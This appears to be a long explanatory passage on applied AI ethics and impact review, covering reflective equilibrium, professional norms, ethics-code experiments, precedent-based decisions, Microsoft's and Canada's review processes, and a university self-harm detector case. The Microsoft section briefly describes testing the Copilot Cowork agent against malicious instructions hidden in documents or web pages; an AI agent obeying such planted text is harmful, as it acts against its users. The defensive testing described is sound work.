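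Suppose staff at the university believe that nobody should read private messages without consent. They also judge that someone should help a student who writes that she will kill herself tonight. They trust this judgement more than the principle, so they change the principle to allow scanning that prevents serious harm. But the new principle would also allow the university to scan for drug dealing, which they reject. They therefore narrow it to allow scanning only to protect the person who wrote the message, and only to offer that person help.

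This version would still let the university scan students' emails to their friends. If staff find that unacceptable, they have to explain why the chatbot is different. One possible reason is that students who write to the chatbot are addressing the university, which they aren't doing when they email a friend. Staff may not have noticed this distinction until they tested the principle.

The philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for wide reflective equilibrium, which also includes background theories about people and society. Using this method, the staff would have to ask what privacy is for. If privacy matters partly because people need it to seek help, evidence that scanning stops students from confiding would count against scanning, even for someone whose main concern is saving lives.

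Critics object that the starting judgements may be biased, and the method may then only make a prejudice more consistent. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% of people preferred the programme that would certainly save 200. When they described the results as deaths, 22% chose the same programme. University staff might similarly favour the detector after hearing that it finds 80 students at risk, and oppose it after hearing that it wrongly flags 995.

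Staff can guard against this by describing each option in both ways and distrusting any judgement that changes with the wording. Daniels's background theories can also help, because staff may be able to use psychology to trace a judgement to a known bias. But these checks work only for biases that someone thinks to look for. A prejudice that everyone involved shares could easily go unnoticed, which is a reason to include students.

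### When only outsiders see a grey area

Some of these questions may already have answers in the norms of the field where the AI is used. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that people who work on AI too often overlook these norms and treat AI as new moral ground. He builds on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, according to which the right way to share personal information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient, for example, expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer. Mussgnug extends the idea to other norms, including professional standards of evidence and good practice.

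One of his examples is mental-health chatbots. Their suppliers promise something comparable to therapy, but some have shared users' sensitive data for targeted marketing, which a therapist could not do. Other developers offer software that diagnoses mental illness from statistical patterns. A psychiatrist is supposed to rule out other conditions one by one, consider the patient's culture, and weigh the benefits of an early diagnosis against the harm of a wrong label.

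Mussgnug finds the same problem in international development, where researchers train models to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile-phone data. Specialists in measuring poverty have long known they must justify how they define it and check their figures. Developers of these models often do neither, so aid may go to the wrong places.

On this view, talk of new ethical territory makes matters worse because it draws attention to inventing principles for AI and lets developers treat a field's existing norms as optional until someone has translated them for AI. Mussgnug counts Moor, who introduced the idea of a "policy vacuum" to computer ethics, among those who started this habit. He also quotes Donald Gotterbarn, a critic of the early field, who joked that if using a computer makes a problem one of computer ethics, then robbing someone with a scalpel is a problem of medical ethics.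 Pareto Boada and Torras (2024), in *To each technology its own ethics?*, also agree with critics who question the growth of a separate ethics for each technology.

A counsellor at the university could have immediately pointed out that the chatbot's opening screen wrongly promises privacy without mentioning any exceptions. Counsellors explain the exceptions before a student confides in them. The administrators who bought the chatbot may treat an error familiar to counsellors as a new dilemma about AI.

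Existing norms can be bad, and some reflect racism or sexism. Mussgnug answers that they still deserve initial respect, and that a developer may depart from one only after understanding it and showing what is wrong with it. This seems a sensible default, since asking a counsellor how her profession handles the problem takes little effort.

The default is less helpful when experienced people are also unsure. Doctors knew the norms of medicine well when ventilators arrived, but those norms didn't cover when to switch one off. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that anti-trafficking professionals have established ways to handle a witness statement or a victim's disclosure, but that a risk score may not fit any of them. The software treats some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, even though they also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A police officer can't judge how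 far to trust such a score from her experience with witnesses.

Two professions can also have settled norms that conflict. The developers of the chatbot for possible trafficking victims avoided collecting information that could identify users, because an abuser might find it. An investigator in the same study wanted to link as much data as possible, and said that if people were being exploited, those responsible "have no right to privacy". Each followed the priorities of their own work. If both wanted to use the same data, they would need a further reason to prefer one set of norms.

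General-purpose chatbots raise this problem within a single conversation. A student may ask a university's chatbot about a late fee, say she has run out of money, and then write that she sees no reason to go on. A finance office keeps records of fee enquiries for other staff to consult, while a counselling service restricts access to its notes. Mussgnug says that a system used in many settings must respect the norms of each, as people do when they move between work, church and friends' homes. This is reasonable, but the university has to decide how to store the conversation before it knows what the student will disclose.

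A professional norm can also conflict with wider moral values. Asscher (2026) points out in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that research and policy on AI ethics usually assume general values, while systems for law, medicine and translation have in effect followed professional ones. Asscher argues that the literature has not yet resolved this conflict.

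Finally, a technology may do harm without breaking any existing norm. Van de Poel raised this worry about a broader version of contextual integrity that O'Neill proposed in 2022. Suppose students gradually stop talking to one another about their troubles because the chatbot is always available. No counsellor, lecturer or administrator has broken a professional rule, but the university may still have made its students lonelier. To decide whether to limit the chatbot's use, the university would need principles or a comparison with another technology.

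### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Professional codes contain principles that experts have already partly specified. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience.

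Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at an invented company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them based on real questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

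The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, developers could copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code. Among students, 93% of those who saw the code chose to stay late, compared with 94% of those who did not.

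Codes may still be useful despite this result. Nearly all the students made the same choice about the hard drive, so the code had little room to change their answers. The comparison group had also heard that ethics was central to the company, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those without it. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would require more than 200 people in each group. The participants were also stating intentions, not making real decisions at work.

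Mentioning a real scandal was associated with a clearer difference in students' decisions. One dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars contained software that reduced emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 agreed to write the software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics.

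McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resemble notorious cases, much as a casuist would recommend. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Dieselgate, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. McNamara and colleagues cite eight studies from other fields. In six, people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and the other two found no significant effect. A code can also be useful after a decision. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) quotes the philosopher Michael Davis, who argued that codes are central to judging engineers' conduct as well as to advising them. An engineer who refuses to write cheating software can cite the code to her manager, even if she didn't need it to know that the software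 was wrong.

### Collections of decided cases

Casuistry would be easier if practitioners could look up how others had decided similar cases. The ACM has a repository of case studies that apply its code, and a blog called "Ask an Ethicist" where people can submit dilemmas from their work. Some companies keep internal databases of AI failures and user complaints, according to the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. A record of failures shows what went wrong, but a practitioner looking for a precedent also needs to know what options people had and why they chose one.

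Feng and colleagues proposed a way to build a larger collection of cases and tried parts of it on requests to a chatbot for legal advice. They gathered 33 cases, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data asks what its legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts then discussed which kind of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to specific advice, and which facts affected their view. For the game company, those facts included whether any users were children and what data it collected.

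A language model then wrote variations on each case by changing one of these facts at a time. In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each possible answer is, and correct cases that make no sense. A group of universities could build a similar collection of student support cases that vary in how explicit the message is, whether the student is under 18, and what the opening screen promises.

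*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the appeal of this approach much as Toulmin might have. People who can't agree on broad principles may still agree on particular cases, and the pattern of their agreements can guide an AI system in more detail than a short list of principles can.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 other people, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated how toxic social media posts were. Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others marked which of up to 15 similar past cases applied, and the decisions in the marked cases determined the result.

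In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases matched the group's actual decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often than decisions based on written rules did. Language models that followed the same procedure improved by 21 to 33 points in those four groups. The exception was the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, whose moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

In those four groups, the improvement depended on making the precedents binding. Participants also made a free decision after reading the past cases, and these decisions were not significantly better than those based on rules. This is relevant to the worry about convenient analogies, because people who must follow the cases they select have less freedom to reach the answer they prefer. In AmItheAsshole, by contrast, only the free decisions were significantly better than those based on rules.

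Chen and Zhang measured agreement with a group's existing decisions, not whether those decisions were right. If a university had wrongly treated bleak jokes in a second language as warning signs, making its past decisions binding would lead it to repeat the error more consistently. Courts can overrule a bad precedent, but Chen and Zhang's procedure treated every past decision as correct. A university that adopted it would need to decide who could overturn a past decision, and on what grounds.

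## How does a structured impact review reach a decision?

Principles and precedents are of little use if nobody applies them before a system goes live. An impact review is a procedure for doing so. A group examines whom a system may harm or help, then decides to proceed, change the plan, limit it or stop. Most reviews follow roughly these steps:

1. Someone checks whether the planned use needs a review at all.
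2. The team describes the system, its purpose and how people might misuse it.
3. They list the people it may affect, including those who will never use it.
4. For each possible harm, they judge how severe and how likely it is, how many people it would reach, and whether anyone could undo it.
5. They choose safeguards and judge the harm that would remain.
6. A named person or committee approves, limits or refuses the use.
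7. They record which changes would reopen the case.

Comparing the harms is difficult. In the student-support case, wrong flags would be common but mostly minor, because a counsellor can apologise and delete the record. Driving a suicidal student away from help would be rarer but might be irreversible. Many organisations rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose staff give a wrong flag 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood, and a death 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood. Both harms then score 10, although hardly anyone would think them equally serious. The ratings put harms in order but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

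### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has run a central review of high-impact AI uses since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a planned product or customer project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
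- cause significant physical or psychological injury, which is a concern with safety alerts in industrial workplaces
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision could if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

The programme had received more than 1,900 submissions by June 2026, over 450 of them in the previous 12 months. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also bars some "restricted" uses outright, even if a team adds safeguards.

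Microsoft now has separate requirements for applications it buys from other companies, and these requirements are closer to the university's situation. Staff check whether the use is sensitive or restricted and read the developer's account of what the application can and cannot do. They may also examine its protections against self-harm content. They then assess the likelihood and impact of each risk, add safeguards, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. Whoever supervises the application needs training and a way to override or halt it.

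Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, arranges meetings and does other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft says the agent's "agentic capabilities" qualified it for review, although none of the three triggers mentions agents. Reviewers apparently treat some new capabilities as reason enough to look for harms.

One worry was that someone could hide malicious instructions in a document or web page that Cowork reads. The developers tested for this and reported "a higher degree of resistance", but did not say what they were comparing it with or how much resistance would have been enough. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Managers do this lawfully, and many would welcome the help, so someone at Microsoft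 must have decided that an agent should not do it. The published account states this decision without giving the reasons for it.

Copilot Health answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records and data from wearable devices. The two main risks Microsoft describes are that the answers might not come from credible sources and that the chatbot might answer without knowing enough about the user. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team therefore programmed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, who matched the people in its user research.

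Both risks concern the quality of the answers. A reviewer could also ask whether people will put off seeing a doctor once a chatbot has answered them well, a problem that better answers might make worse.

In its account of its release reviews, Microsoft does not report how many uses reviewers refused, how many they changed, or how often they disagreed. Nor does it name who gave final approval for Cowork or Copilot Health. A count of refusals alone would be hard to interpret, since teams may drop a doubtful plan before submitting it. But without any such figures, outsiders can tell how busy the programme is but know little about how strict it is. Other evidence is needed to show whether reviews change what organisations deploy.

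The three triggers are of little use when nobody yet understands what a technology might do. In 2025 Microsoft launched an Emerging Technologies programme for risks that its formal policy may not cover. Its early subjects included chatbots that remember users and agents that operate a computer as a person would. Staff start from the company's general AI principles and give product teams provisional guidance, which can later become a requirement.

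According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company has rebuilt its internal standard to make such additions easier. Core requirements always apply, but requirements for particular scenarios can change as risks change. One new set covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember users between sessions. Developers have to prevent these chatbots from behaving too much like people and help users avoid emotional entanglement. Beauchamp and Childress would call this specification, although an engineer still has to decide how much human-like behaviour is too much.

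### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal departments must complete the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire, before they automate any part of an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for its impact, and 62 for the project, the technology and the type of decision. The safeguard questions are worth up to 77.

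The calculation has three steps:

- Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
- If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, which means 62 points or more, take 15% off the raw score.
- Divide the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the level.

The approvals and human involvement in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. A deputy head is a department's most senior official.

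| Level | Score | Impact | Extra approval | Who may make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | None | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High | Deputy head | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Treasury Board | A person |

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If it gets 62 points for its safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III. A one-point difference can therefore determine whether the deputy head has to approve the system and whether a person has to make the final decision in each case.

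The scoring has some odd consequences for unclear cases. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a poorly understood system can look safer than one they have studied. A department can also get the full deduction without consulting anyone outside the team, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points. Low scores in one area can also offset high scores in another. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score only 31%, which is Level II, though no real system is likely to produce that result.

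Even a system scored at Level IV can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it, and the form contains no criteria for when the board should refuse.

One completed form shows how much depends on the person answering. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for sorting reassessments of unemployment benefit, of which there are about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether a claimant's benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, and the department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change. In the worst case, a claimant who was owed more money would not get it.

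The official answered that these claimants were not "particularly vulnerable" and that the stakes were not very high, and each answer earned zero points. Someone else might well say that unemployed people waiting for money are vulnerable. The official also chose "little to no impact" for the effects on people's rights, equality, privacy, health and finances, and justified several of these answers with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

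The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required no peer review or extra approval. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the model drew on several sources. The official reported that the system would connect to other IT systems, but later in the form reported that its information stayed in a closed system with no such connections. The two answers may refer to different things, but they earned points on both sides of the calculation.

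This was an earlier version of the questionnaire, with different totals. Canada has revised the criteria and the scoring over time, and the officials in charge call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments have to publish their completed forms, so outsiders can see and dispute the answer about vulnerability. Outsiders can't do this with most of Microsoft's cases.

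### How other public instruments treat unclear cases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations using it describe the system and its context, measure the risks, and then decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The framework does not produce a score. NIST advises organisations to stop if the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, but lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to set that limit. The framework therefore does not answer the university's question about 995 wrong flags.

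The European Union's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. Before a public body first deploys a system for most of these uses, it must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. The same duty applies to private organisations that provide public services and to some uses in banking and insurance. The assessment must cover how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

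This duty has not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments also let organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment and instruct the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire.

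A list of high-risk uses is clear about the uses its drafters anticipated. In education, the EU's list covers admissions, evaluating learning, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A self-harm detector fits none of these categories. Someone could argue that it is a form of emergency healthcare triage, which appears elsewhere on the list, but the university could just as easily conclude that it does not have to do an assessment. A supplier can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The supplier must still document that judgement, and national authorities can ask to see it.

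In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding review method called HUDERIA. Reviewers first look for features of the system and its setting that make harm more likely. They then consult the people it may affect, assess the possible harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to prevent or repair them. They judge each harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. Reviewers also have to consider how their own position might limit what they notice. That could have helped the university's administrators, who missed a problem with the promise on the opening screen that any counsellor would have noticed. Consultation will not settle what to do if the students and the counsellors disagree.

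ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, guides organisations in designing their own impact reviews. It covers when to carry out a review, who is responsible, what to record, who approves the result and when to revisit it. Organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. This suits a university that wants to write its own triggers for a review, but it also lets a company that wants few reviews set its thresholds high.

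These instruments differ in who makes the difficult judgement and when. In Canada, much of it happens in the answers to individual questions, where few people may notice it. In the EU, legislators made part of it when they wrote the list. NIST and ISO leave it to the organisation, while HUDERIA at least specifies whom reviewers should ask.

### The student-support case under review

Any organisation can use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire released under an open licence. Suppose the university fills it in for the option of flagging every student.

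Staff first have to decide whether the feature needs a review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a chatbot that directs people to government websites is exempt, while a system that generates a score or classification about a client is covered. The university's chatbot would probably have been exempt while it only answered questions about timetables and fees. The detector scores students, so it looks more like the second example. Upgrading a system's analytical capabilities also requires reassessment. Even a small trial would be covered if counsellors acted on the results.

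The table lists the main questions. The middle column shows what staff can establish from the figures in the case or by asking the supplier, and the last column shows the moral judgement that the form leaves to them.

| Question | What staff can find out | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature support a decision that affects students' interests? | Counsellors receive names and decide whom to call | Whether an unrequested call affects a student's "interests" |
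| Are the people affected particularly vulnerable? | About 100 of 20,000 are at acute risk | Whether to answer for the 100 or for everyone whose messages the software reads |
| Are the stakes very high? | Some flags may prevent a suicide, and most will be wrong | Whether a small chance of saving a life makes every flag a high-stakes decision |
| How large is the impact on dignity, privacy and autonomy? | The software scores every message and wrongly flags 995 students | How bad a wrong flag is, and whether many small intrusions add up to a large one |
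| How large is the impact on health? | The detector misses 20 students at acute risk | Whether the university is responsible for missing people whom nobody was looking for before |
| Can anyone reverse the effects? | Counsellors can delete a record | Whether deleting it restores a confidence that the university has broken |
| Whom did the university consult? | The students' union objected | How much weight the objection deserves if counsellors disagree |

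Anyone who completes the form has to make these judgements, even if only by ticking a box. Suppose the undisputed answers come to 78 points, and two people who agree about every fact answer the disputed questions differently. An administrator who sees the feature as a welfare service might add 4 points, for a total of 82, or 49%. That puts the feature at Level II, where nobody senior needs to see it. A students' union officer might add 14 points, for a total of 92, or 54%. That puts it at Level III, where the head of the university has to approve it.

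The university would not need to fill in a form to flag no one, because it would not be deploying anything. This favours inaction. The head of counselling may think it wrong to leave the feature off, but she would have no chance to say so if a review starts only when someone wants to turn something on. Canadian officials do have to state what would happen if they did not deploy a system, but in the benefits case, answering that the service would suffer delays added 2 points to the risk score. The university could avoid this bias by answering the same questions for all three options and comparing the results.

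The reviewers should also explain each disputed answer in a sentence beside it, because a later reader can learn almost nothing from "Moderate impact on privacy" alone. For example, they might write, "We think a wrong flag is a minor harm because a counsellor will first send a private message and will not contact anyone else." A later reader can check that reason, and it commits the university to responding that way. If security staff later started visiting students' rooms, the reason would no longer hold and the university would have to reopen the case.

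A review like this would probably change the plan. The reviewers could adopt the casuist's combination of an opt-in, direct offers of help and a human response to explicit suicide plans, starting with a trial limited to adults. The head of the university would approve the trial and put in writing which students it would probably miss. The university would reopen the decision if it adopted a new version of the detector, extended the scheme to students under 18 or found that fewer students were confiding in the chatbot. Other reviewers might weigh the same harms differently, and the university would then need a way to resolve the dispute.

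### When software decides which cases get a review

A large company cannot give every new feature a long review. Between July 2025 and June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases to Microsoft's release reviews, or almost 50 a week. Microsoft has therefore automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a few "fact-based questions", and software uses their answers to direct them to the requirements for that type of product. Microsoft says this helps non-experts and that it has added quality controls, but its description of the sorting includes no error rate.

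NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. However, according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

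With automated sorting, two teams with the same product should get the same answer, and experts can spend their time on harder cases. If the questions concern facts rather than whether the team sees a problem, sorting also catches some teams that would never have asked for a review, such as the team of the data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that a project raised no responsible AI concerns.

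Novel cases can look routine because the questions are written in advance and will mostly reflect harms the company already knows about. The supplier of the self-harm detector could truthfully answer that the software diagnoses nobody, plays no part in admissions or grades, and leaves every decision to a trained counsellor. A sorting program might well rate that as low risk. The most important fact, that students believe their conversations are private, would come up only if someone had thought to ask. Meta's promise to keep people reviewing novel cases has the same weakness, because someone or something must first recognise that a case is novel.

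Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a company's software sorts 2,500 cases, of which 50 are novel and serious. It wrongly treats 25 of those 50 as routine and sorts every other case correctly. The software is right 99% of the time but misses half of the cases that most needed a person's attention.

Experts could recheck a random sample of the routine cases, but the sample would have to be fairly large. In this example, a sample of 100 from the 2,475 cases that the software classified as routine would contain one of the 25 mistakes on average, and would have about a 36% chance of containing none. It would take less work to catch some of these cases at the start. The questionnaire can include the answers "don't know" and "none of these fits", and the software can send anyone who chooses either one to a human reviewer. Canada's rule instead gives unknown answers the lowest score.

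## Does impact review change what is deployed?

Microsoft reports how many cases its reviewers see but not how many they refuse, so evidence on whether review changes anything has to come from other sources. Review often changes what people write about a project and sometimes changes the project itself, especially when the reviewers control something the team needs, such as funding. None of the main studies measured whether review prevented harm.

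### A review that controls the money

In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review, a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. Researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute do not get the money until they complete the review. American universities already have ethics boards for research on people, but those boards consider harm to a study's participants, not to society.

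Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to other countries, then explain what they will do about each one. In early rounds, many named a risk but argued that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require a specific plan for reducing each risk. At least two panellists read each proposal, and the panel asks the teams whose proposals worry it most to respond.

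Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the teams behind all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. The panel asked one team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether the software would concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep enrolled. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the tutors with diverse groups of students.

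Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use to monitor their staff. The researchers first promised to protect the data they collected themselves. After the panel objected, they also promised to explain the privacy features in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, but it is a weak safeguard because a company that copies the technology can leave those features out.

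Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and got replies from 23. Of those who replied, 58% said that the review had influenced their design. Because there were so few replies, the 95% confidence interval reported by Stanford University is wide, from 37% to 77%. The researchers also interviewed 16 people from 15 projects, and only four could name a concrete change. One of them, whose project concerned well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question. Another interviewee said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

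The study had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers thought about ethics beforehand. A few participants said they had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The answers also concern research plans, not what anyone later deployed.

The panel was better at finding risks than at weighing them. In 26 of the 35 small projects, it raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. But one medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives", which is often the hardest part of a decision in a grey area.

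By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that awards the grants. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realised that someone could use their software to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel for more advice.

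### A review at the end of the research

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tried a much lighter requirement in 2020. Every paper had to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Researchers had usually finished the research by the time they wrote the statement.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The conference allowed this for very theoretical work, and 25% of theory papers opted out, compared with only 2% of papers on applications. Some authors took the task seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to more than 4,000 words.

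Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some researchers wrote only about benefits, and others wrote that the consequences depended on how people used the work. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, who tended to see the statement as a burden and mostly spent less than two hours on it.

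These studies show what authors wrote in their impact statements, but not whether writing them changed the research. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The conference's separate ethics review had more direct effects. That year NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The review affected very few papers, and authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

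Nishi and colleagues traced what authors do after a rejection. They used another large conference, ICLR, because it publishes every submission and review. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers there flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, and 1,857 of these were later rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later versions of 446 and compared each with the original:

| What authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
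|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, researchers removed identifying details from their data, added safety tests or restricted access to what they had built. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had been rejected.

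The 17% may understate the effect of a flag. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and authors who made changes to get their paper accepted. Some flags may have been mistaken, in which case ignoring them was reasonable. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, too few to show what usually motivates a change.

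The Stanford and ICLR figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from a survey and the other from reading papers, but timing and control over resources plausibly explain some of the difference. A Stanford team can still change its plan and needs the panel's approval before it is funded. Researchers whose paper is rejected have already finished the work and can submit it to another conference.

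### Comparing ideas before building any of them

A company could start even earlier, when it is choosing what to build. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, asked 15 professionals to do this in a 90-minute online workshop. In four teams, the participants imagined that they worked for an educational technology company. The recruitment notices did not mention ethics, so the study was less likely to attract only people who already cared about it.

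Each team considered six ideas. Working alone, participants first rated the ideas by answering 15 questions on topics such as revenue, technical performance, running costs and harm. Then they discussed their ratings and placed each idea on a grid of risk and benefit.

All four teams judged two of the ideas to be high-risk and low-benefit. One was software that graded teachers using classroom video, test scores and student evaluations. The teams thought school administrators might want it, but that the harm to teachers outweighed the possible income. They also doubted it would work or pay for itself, so ethics was not their only reason. The other was a camera system for detecting signs of cheating in exams, such as unusual eye movements. Participants worried that it would flag nervous students as cheating.

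The teams agreed quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" They also tried to improve the weaker ideas. For example, one participant suggested turning an automatic essay marker into a tool that gives teachers example essays for comparison.

This was a fairly easy test. Jung and colleagues had deliberately included some risky ideas, drawing on a database of AI incidents, and nobody's job or budget depended on the answers. The study also had no comparison teams that discussed the ideas without the questions, so the participants might have rejected the same two anyway. In their real jobs, most had no say in which new products their employer developed. Those who had some say reported that board members or investors often overrode them.

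Jung and colleagues cite research in which people were more reluctant to criticise a design when they saw it on its own. That is another reason for the university to review all its chatbot options together, not only the one the supplier prefers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam put a model through a much longer review and then tried it on real people. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, which scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused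 nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

The city followed most of the usual advice. It chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan for Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its members' comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, but the city continued it. The council said that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

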